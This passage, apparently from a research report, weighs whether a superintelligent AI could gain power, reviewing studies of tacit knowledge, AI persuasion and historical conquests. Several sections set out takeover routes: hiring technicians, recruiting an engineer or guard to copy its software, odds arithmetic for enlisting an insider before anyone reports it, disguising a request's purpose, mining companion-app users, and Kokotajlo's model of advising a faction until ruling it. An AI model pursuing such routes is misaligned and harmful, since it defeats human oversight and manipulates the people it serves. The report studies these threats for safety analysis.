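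Tacit knowledge was only part of the difficulty. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in a DNA assembly task, where the models often recommended the wrong materials. These were failures of explicit knowledge, and they are becoming less common. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

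The pattern of successes also fits poorly with the idea that tacit knowledge was the main barrier. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The researchers expected it to be hard for that reason, but more than half of the participants with only the internet succeeded. Assembling DNA involves more desk work, yet it proved much harder. Better models might therefore have helped more than the low completion rates suggest.

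Developers have begun to make their tests more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that require AI agents to interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests based on published figures tend to leave these out. Good results would show that an AI can work out what happened in an experiment, but somebody would still have to carry out the experiment.

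### Mirrors and rare earths

One skilled person in a laboratory may know everything a visitor needs to learn, but a factory's knowledge may be divided among hundreds of people. Noah Smith's Noahpinion essay gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall.

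Smith argues that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company makes the mirrors. Each employee uses a different set of small techniques, often without noticing them. Smith reasons that Chinese hackers would have stolen a blueprint if one existed, and that Chinese companies would have paid former employees millions if a few of them could explain the method. This evidence is plausible but indirect, because a company might also fail to copy the mirrors if it lacks specialised equipment or suppliers. Smith does not try to separate these causes.

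Smith's other example is refining rare earths, metals that are difficult to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning to do this cheaply. Other countries can do it too, but at a much higher cost. Lacking the know-how mainly makes the product more expensive. That matters a great deal to a business, but much less to an agent that needs a small amount and can afford to pay.

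To close the gap, Smith suggests that American refiners give their workers smart glasses and gloves that record their work, and put sensors throughout their plants. An AI could combine the data and propose many small changes. Most might fail, but the refiner would keep the ones that worked and try again.

But sensors in an American plant cannot record what Chinese workers know. They would help the AI rediscover similar techniques by experiment, perhaps much faster than the Chinese refiners first found them. To record existing know-how, the AI would need sensors at a place that already had it, such as Zeiss, and that would require the owner's permission or spying.

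### What recordings can capture

In his sapphire study, Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that one scientist can pick up by visiting another. An AI might get most of them in other ways:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What might replace the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Details that the laser builders kept out of their articles | Full publication, or theft |
| Not thought worth mentioning | The length of the laser's wire | A recording of the whole process |
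| Easier to show than to describe | How healthy cells look | Many labelled images |
| Unnoticed even by the expert | A component wrongly thought unimportant | Sensors and experiments |
| Used without knowing how | Speaking one's native language | A very large number of examples |

Collins thought that people could pass on the last kind only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. The fluency of language models shows that a machine can learn such a skill from examples even if people cannot put it into words. But the models learned from an enormous amount of text, and no comparable record exists of people polishing mirrors.

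Some know-how has to be rebuilt at each site even if it is written down, because it concerns particular machines, materials and people. The Glasgow physicists once spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging a sapphire crystal that their Moscow colleague had left with them, but their results were far from the figure he had told them to expect. He then checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said, so even a perfect recording of his technique would not have helped. Biological work has more of this variation, because living organisms change and respond to small differences in handling.

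Suppose a new plant has 200 settings to adjust, and testing each one takes a day. Workers starting from scratch and testing one setting at a time would need 200 days. If recordings from a similar plant gave an AI the right value for 150 settings, 50 days of testing would remain. A more intelligent system might reduce this by testing several settings at once or by predicting some from the plant's design. But it would still have to run any test whose result depended on a property of the plant that nobody had measured.

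### Hiring the hands

An agent that lacks a skill can also hire someone who has it. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, in Washington, he brought in a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it. The rules of Active Site's trial barred the beginners from seeking human help. An AI with money could employ experienced technicians and do the planning itself. OpenAI has described such a collaboration, in which GPT-5 improved a standard laboratory method over several rounds of experiments at the biotechnology company Red Queen Bio.

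Hiring works best when one or two people can supply the necessary skill. To reproduce Zeiss's mirrors, an AI might have to recruit a large part of the workforce, and the company would notice. Skilled employees are also better able than beginners to recognise what they are helping to make, and they can refuse or report it.

Robots would remove that risk. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) reports on AI-run laboratories designed to take over researchers' most laborious tasks. The owner of such a laboratory could copy a skill from one robot to all others of the same design, even if nobody could explain how the skill worked. Each new site would still need some adjustment for its own materials and equipment, but people would no longer have to pass on the skill through a slow apprenticeship.

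Until such robots can do most skilled work, an AI will need time for practice to build something difficult, and practice is hard to hide. Mackenzie and Spinardi say that American intelligence could monitor even South Africa's small, secret nuclear programme in reasonable detail.

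## Persuasion experiments: how far argument moves people

An AI that still depended on people's cooperation might pay them, deceive them, or persuade them to help. Some people expect a superintelligence to be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, and Bostrom lists "social manipulation" among the superpowers an AI system might develop.

Barak and Edelman doubt that an advantage in intelligence helps much with persuasion, and say that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows this. But people do get bones away from dogs, usually by offering something better.

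The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the sceptical case in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people evolved to check what others tell them, because anyone who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. They compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker's interests match their own. On this view, propaganda mostly succeeds when people already wanted to hear its message, and people seldom act on an absurd belief if doing so would do them much harm.

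### Campaigns and chatbots

Election campaigns provide a human baseline, because they spend heavily on persuasion and researchers can measure the results. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 American field experiments on advertising and on contact such as door-to-door canvassing, and ran nine more themselves. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets. Their best guess was that contact in the last two months before an election changes one vote for every 800 people reached.

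Campaigns did better when they reached people long before election day, but those effects faded. They also did better on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. Choosing the right people to talk to helped too. The canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters were persuadable. In one state, choosing voters this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polls and intuition, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017).

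AI chatbots have produced larger effects in experiments. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Three rounds of messages moved support by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Science in Poland reports that this was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Scientific American reports that the largest shift came in an experiment with only 500 people, who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

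The chatbots had the least effect on the American presidential race, where people already knew the candidates and had strong party loyalties, and the most on an unfamiliar question. This fits the pattern in the field experiments. But people who rate a candidate higher may not vote for that candidate, and these participants had agreed to talk, unlike most people a canvasser calls on.

### Model size, training and facts

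An early test of whether larger language models are more persuasive suggested a low ceiling on persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, showed Americans short political messages written by people or by one of 24 language models. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The largest models were hardly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and none was significantly better than the human writers. The larger models' advantage seemed to come only from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did perfectly. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for such messages, but noted that models trained to persuade might exceed it.

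Conversations with AI persuade people more than single messages do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from a similar model. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect.

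Training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than increasing its size. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of freely available models, and made a small model at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, though they were thought to be the same size and OpenAI had only trained them differently in the later stages. A tenfold increase in computing power added 1.6 points, so getting the same 3.5-point gain from size alone would take about 160 times the computing power.

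The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, while telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. These results count against the idea that AI will control people by finding each person's weak spot, though the models knew only a few facts about each person, far less than an AI would know if it had read someone's private messages for years.

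Making models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in a typical conversation. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

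### Do people notice falsehoods?

If people are as vigilant as Mercier believes, true claims should be easier to argue for than false ones. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues tested this with conspiracy theories. GPT-4 talked with each participant about a theory they believed and argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not risen again two months later.

In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the experiment with 2,193 American adults, removing one possible cause of the effect at a time. The AI remained about as persuasive when they warned people that it would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or replaced it with a single message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI not to use facts and arguments. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language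 models* (2026) reports that the method also reduced belief in new theories in the days after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk.

These results support Mercier's claim that people respond to good reasons, but a similar experiment, in which AI also argued for conspiracy theories, fits it less well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards then argued for or against it. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily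 and had similar effects.

The truth had some advantages. Arguing against a theory was more than twice as likely to move someone by 40 points or more as arguing for it. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6. A second conversation that corrected the false claims left people less inclined to believe the theory than they had been at the start. Correction therefore works well, but only if someone knows it is needed. Most participants had little to lose by being wrong, so the experiment did not test people in the situations where Mercier expects them to be most careful.

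### Against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI is more persuasive than people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

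| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 14 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

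The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. A typical debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that at equal speed the AI was no better than the best-prepared humans at choosing what to say. Some of its claims were false, but the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

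When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Is there a ceiling?

These experiments show steeply diminishing returns but no fixed ceiling. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.6 points, so gaining another 14 points through size alone would take nearly nine such increases. Among the leading models in the 2025 experiments, size made no reliable difference, because differences in training mattered more. The newer models in the debater study moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with an estimated 16 for the best combination in 2025. That might indicate a plateau, but the issues were different and nobody had trained the newer models specifically to persuade.

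More facts also bring diminishing returns. The unrestricted AI in the debater study made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, roughly three times as many as the restricted one, and moved opinion about four points further. Across all the groups, the shift rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so another tripling might add another four points. But the AI already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which take eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three times as many would take 24 minutes, and the reader's time and patience would then be the limiting factor, however fast the AI could write.

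A more intelligent AI might overcome this limit by choosing better arguments instead of making more of them. The experiments provide little evidence of how much that would help, since none of the models was far above human level at choosing arguments. Such limits also may not be permanent. The 12-point estimate from 2024 applied to single messages from models without special training, and within a year researchers had exceeded it by using conversations and better training.

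### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions may not be enough to make them act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign.

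Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. The AI therefore mainly got sympathisers to act, as Mercier would expect.

In the debater study's test with real money, an AI and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. That lead is impressive, but giving a few pence to a well-known charity is very different from betraying an employer. About four and a half months later, their earlier appeals had no detectable effect on a new donation.

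Researchers also paid everyone in these studies to take part. If only 1% of a population would sit through a conversation that moved them 14 points, average opinion would move by 0.14 points. Doubling the number of people who talk to the AI would move the average as much as doubling its persuasiveness, so an AI built into everyday products would have a great advantage over one that had to approach strangers.

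In a public contest, opponents can use AI to reply. They can also damage the reputation of the other side's AI, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that people are harder to persuade when they think an AI is biased. But equal access to AI may not produce an equal contest. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, whoever controls the leading models could decide which positions those models will argue for.

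### Robbers, guards and companions

An AI might be able to gain power without changing public opinion, by winning over only a few people, such as an engineer who can copy its software or a guard who can open a door. The average effect of a nine-minute chat is weak evidence of what the best persuader could achieve with the most suitable target.

The online essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* argues that exceptional humans already achieve feats of this kind. One of its examples is Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender by telephone alone. The essay suggests that if a human can get hostile people to cooperate that quickly, an AI might too.

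A commenter replied that robbers surrounded by police are usually better off surrendering, because the police will not let them trade hostages for an escape. Voss persuaded frightened people to do what was good for them, which is hard but does not conflict with Mercier's view. The essay also cites the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, whose business kept running while he was in prison. His brother ran it, and associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff, which is better evidence for the power of money and loyal allies than for that of argument.

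Another commenter raised a case that is harder for sceptics to explain. The nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev won over his prison guards, who put him in touch with a terrorist group outside, even though they risked severe punishment and he had little to offer them. But he had years to persuade them, and people remember him because he succeeded. Nobody has counted the prisoners who tried and failed, so the case shows that such persuasion is possible but not how often it works.

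In experiments in the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade volunteers, by text alone, to let him out. He reportedly succeeded in three games out of five. However, the volunteers knew it was a game, and he kept the conversations secret, so others cannot judge what persuaded those who let him out.

When a persuader needs only one person to agree, the main danger is that someone will report the attempt first. Suppose an AI approaches employees one at a time, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing to help and a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If the AI were twice as persuasive, so that 2% agreed, the chance would rise to 2/12, or about 17%. If it instead made its requests look innocent enough that only 1% of employees reported them, the chance would be 50%. Choosing targets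 well and hiding the purpose of a request could therefore matter more than eloquence.

An impersonator does not need to persuade people to act against their interests. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues. The employee believed the payments were part of the job. Being wary of arguments does little to prevent this kind of fraud, but a firm can require staff to confirm large payments through a separate channel.

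Long relationships may be the most important thing the experiments leave out. Many people now talk regularly with AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. Suppose one conversation moves someone's opinion by 13 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month, similar to what the studies of single conversations found. If every monthly conversation worked as well as the first, the total shift would approach

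13 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) ≈ 22 points.

Later conversations would probably add less, because the person would already have heard the best arguments. But an AI companion could build trust, learn what the person wants and fears, and wait for a good moment. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people one knows can be unusually effective, and they leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations with AI would add up.

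One criminal case shows the danger chatbots can pose to vulnerable people. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot on the companion app Replika, and it had encouraged him. Chail was mentally ill and seems to have had the idea before he began using the app, so the chatbot probably didn't give him the plan, though it may have strengthened it.

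An AI that controlled a popular companion app could search millions of users for the few already close to doing what it wanted. That would require much less persuasive skill than changing a particular guard's mind, but it would help only if some of those few had the access or authority the AI needed.

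## War and conquest: the Spanish in the Americas and AI in modern command

People who think intelligence can make up for a weak start often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas, as Yudkowsky and Soares do on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, with a few hundred men each, brought down the two largest empires in the Americas. The argument is that if a modest advantage was enough for them, a superintelligence could do far more with a larger one. Whether this follows depends on what the Spaniards' advantage was.

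### Two conquests

Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with 500 or 600 soldiers and fewer than 20 horses. The Aztecs ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of at least 200,000. On his way, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others, above all the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. In November he entered the city as a guest of the emperor Moctezuma and, by the Spanish account, took him hostage. The University of Warwick's *The Conquest of the Mainland* notes that many historians doubt this part of the story.

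The governor of Cuba then sent another Spanish force to arrest Cortés, who had sailed against his wishes. Cortés defeated it and recruited most of its soldiers. While he was away from Tenochtitlan, his deputy massacred unarmed Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city's people rose up against the Spaniards. The Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June 1520, and Aztec warriors killed half of them, along with thousands of their native allies. Smallpox then struck Tenochtitlan while Cortés regrouped in Tlaxcala. He began his final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1% of his army, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The city fell in August.

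Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Smallpox had already killed the emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons had fought a civil war. The winner, Atahualpa, left his main army behind and came to meet Pizarro with several thousand lightly armed men. The Spaniards ambushed them and captured Atahualpa. They ruled through him for months, collected a ransom in gold and executed him in 1533. Inca resistance continued until 1572.

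### Steel, smallpox and civil war

Cortés had only 13 muskets and 14 cannon, and damp often spoiled the powder. According to the Warwick lecture notes, guns mainly frightened people, but steel swords outmatched anything made of stone and wood. On open ground, even a much larger native army stood little chance. The historian Matthew Restall also ranks the sword above the gun and the horse, though a reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*) found his account of Spanish weapons less convincing than the rest of his book. Cortés also relied on Spanish shipbuilding, since he needed ships to control the lake around Tenochtitlan.

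The native allies had their own reasons to fight. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* lists exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms among the Tlaxcalans' rewards for the alliance.

The way the empires were governed also helped the invaders. The historian John Elliott, quoted in the Warwick notes, argues that the Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly because each depended so heavily on a single ruler. Whoever controlled the centre could take over an existing system of tribute and administration. Smaller, less organised peoples held out for longer.

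### Kokotajlo's case for cunning

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that equipment cannot explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and left, although they would have known the country much better. He thinks the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests such as that of the Canary Islands. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, while Atahualpa had never dealt with people like the Spaniards before.

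Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over with only a small lead in technology and cunning. It could advise one human faction in a conflict and gradually become the real ruler.

Readers objected that disease was the main cause of the Spanish conquests. One pointed out that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, and attributed this to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases, which Native Americans lacked. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three history books. He argues that the empires would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards even with 90% fewer people. His critics reply that an empire that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than 90%.

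The order of events in Mexico offers evidence both for and against disease as the explanation for the Spanish conquest. Cortés had won allies and entered the capital before smallpox arrived, so disease cannot explain his early success. But the Aztecs then drove him out, and he took the city only after the epidemic. Smallpox also killed many of his allies.

Kokotajlo's third conqueror, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, had no help from epidemics. Between 1506 and 1513 he seized key ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against enemies who sometimes had more cannon. However, he had better ships and more support from home than Cortés, and he only wanted to control trade by holding ports, a much smaller goal than ruling the empires behind them.

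Many historians now reject the question of how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, calls it misleading because the victors were mostly indigenous. Stefan Rinke, in one of the books Dyck reviews, treats Cortés as a typical minor nobleman trying to get rich. Restall also rejects the idea that the Spaniards won by sheer cunning, according to ICT, a Native American news outlet.

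Kokotajlo says that if the Spaniards had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger. It is stronger as a claim that small forces can conquer large ones. But the conquests would then no longer be evidence about intelligence, and a superintelligence could not count on having the advantages that did matter:

| Cause | How much of it was intelligence? | Could an AI with few resources match it? |
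|---|---|---|
| Steel, ships and horses | Little, since earlier generations developed them | It would have to buy, steal or build its weapons |
| Experience of conquest | Some, in learning from it | It could study history, but not practise a takeover |
| Local allies | Some, in choosing and keeping them | Yes, if it had something to offer one side of a quarrel |
| Disease | None | It could not rely on such luck |
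| Captured rulers | Much, in planning and deception | Perhaps, but modern states can replace their leaders |

### Why plans fail in war

The Prussian soldier Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), who fought against Napoleon, used the word *friction* for the accidents, delays and errors that distinguish real war from war on paper. In *On War*, he wrote that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," and compared fighting a war to walking through water. An army consists of individuals, and any one of them can delay the rest. Fog can hide the enemy, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

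Small chances of failure add up quickly. If a plan has 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of going right, the whole plan works 37% of the time. Making each step 99.9% reliable would raise that to 90%. So would finding a plan with only ten steps, each still 99% reliable. A more intelligent commander may be able to find the shorter plan even without control over the things that make steps fail, such as the weather.

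Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, argues that technology will never remove friction from war. He attributes friction to the physical and mental limits of people under stress, the scattering of vital information across many places and minds, and the tendency of small events in combat to have large, unpredictable effects. In his judgement, the American-led coalition of 1991, with its satellites and radar aircraft, suffered about as much friction as the German army that conquered France in 1940.

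Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, adds that denying this conclusion would require overthrowing the second law of thermodynamics and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, among other things. At most, such results rule out perfect foresight, and they don't show how far friction can fall. Part of his argument also depends on human weakness, and an AI commanding machines would not get tired or panic.

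Gardner (2024) argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that new equipment can also create new kinds of friction. Watts gives the example of digital networks, which help an army see the battlefield but also give a clever enemy more ways to deceive it.

### Cheap predictions, scarce judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) uses economics to argue that AI will make people more important in war. When one input becomes easier to get, the inputs that people use with it become more valuable. AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and of *judgement*, meaning decisions about what matters and which risks are worth taking.

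*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, gives the example of an umbrella. An AI can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella. Someone who thinks getting wet is four times as bad as carrying an umbrella should take one whenever the chance of rain is above 25%, but the forecast cannot determine how much worse getting wet is for that person.

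Commercial firms such as FedEx collect plenty of data and know what they want from it. In war, the enemy hides and lies, and a government's own officials may disagree about the goal. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect military AI to bring uncertainty, organisational friction and constant controversy.

Their conclusion about people assumes that the AI serves someone else. An AI with its own goals would not need people to judge how bad an outcome was. It would still need good data and would have to work out which military successes would advance those goals.

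### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a large test of AI in command. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps select targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They had hit 13,000 within a month.

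The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son took over and Iran kept fighting. Pizarro had gained far more by capturing Atahualpa alive, because the emperor could still give orders. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that few targets were left on the list. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and few ships dared to use the Strait of Hormuz.

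Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He also said military staff have very little time to check whether each proposed target is legitimate.

On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not released its findings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials blamed outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI.

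Faster targeting increases the number of mistakes unless accuracy improves too. If 1% of targets are wrong, 1,000 strikes include ten mistakes and 13,000 include 130. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, which increased. That does not prove that Maven caused the increase. People also make targeting errors without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

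The war fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument well, since AI sped up target selection while old data and poor judgement limited what the strikes achieved. But it is weaker evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Maven was used to help find targets, not to decide whether destroying them would win the war. The United States had also failed to turn superior firepower into lasting success in Vietnam and Afghanistan, long before it had such software. A system with better strategic judgement might have advised against this war or fought it differently.

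### War games between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested strategic judgement directly by having three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents.

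The models bluffed and reasoned about each other's beliefs. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model gave in or withdrew.

Success depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against rival models without a deadline, but only a third of those with one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Claude won eight of its 12 games against rivals overall, but with so few games, the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 39% to 86%.

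Payne's models played only each other, so the results cannot show whether the models are better strategists than people. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared the models of the time with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and took little account of differences between opponents.

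*Not Yet* (2026) found a similar weakness in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among battlefields. The most successful human players concentrated on five of the nine battlefields and kept small forces on the other four. The models proposed sensible plans, but these were less suited to how others actually played, and the humans did better.

How researchers present a decision also affects what the models do. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the researchers presented the decision as a move in a board game. Their moves may therefore be weak evidence of how they would act if they believed the weapons were real.

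More realistic tests take a lot of time or money. *WARBENCH* (2026) uses 136 combat scenarios that each took three to five hours to check and annotate, yet it warns that its simplifications limit what the results show about real combat. *Age of LLM* (2026), a contest with hidden information, had a budget for only 54 matches. All these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026.

### Coalitions against a rising power

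Two-player war games leave out the danger that a would-be conqueror's rivals will unite against it. Suppose a power is twice as strong as each of three rivals. Under Tullock's contest formula with *r* = 5, it beats all three 91% of the time if it fights them one at a time and its strength doesn't change. If they combine their strength against it, it wins only 12% of the time.

Napoleon's opponents did not need a better general to defeat him once they stopped fighting where his skill counted most. In 1813 several of them agreed to avoid battle with Napoleon himself where they could and to attack his marshals instead. That autumn their combined armies outnumbered and defeated him at Leipzig, and he abdicated the following spring.

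In Mexico the same tendency helped the newcomer, because the Aztecs were the strongest local power and their enemies joined Cortés, who seemed much less dangerous. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. A coalition protects its members only if they recognise the danger while they can still defeat it. An AI that looked weak and useful might attract partners as Cortés did, for example a government that feared a rival country more than it feared the AI.

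Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. People obey whoever they expect others to obey, so each victory brings in allies for the next battle. A force of 500 that doubled with every victory would reach 128,000 after eight. Kokotajlo therefore argues that a conqueror does not need to start with more power than everyone else combined.

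No one has conquered the world, which suggests that conquest doesn't always make further conquest easier. A participant in the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk said that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation. Others suggested that messages took too long to cross large empires and that people felt less need to stay united once their enemies were weak and far away.

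Alliances also depend on negotiation, at which AI has already done well. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players make and break agreements while competing for control of Europe. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of people who had played more than one game in an online league. But players in the game can't switch each other off, and they don't answer to voters as elected leaders do. Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the Iran war had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November 2026 elections.

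### Faster recovery and many copies

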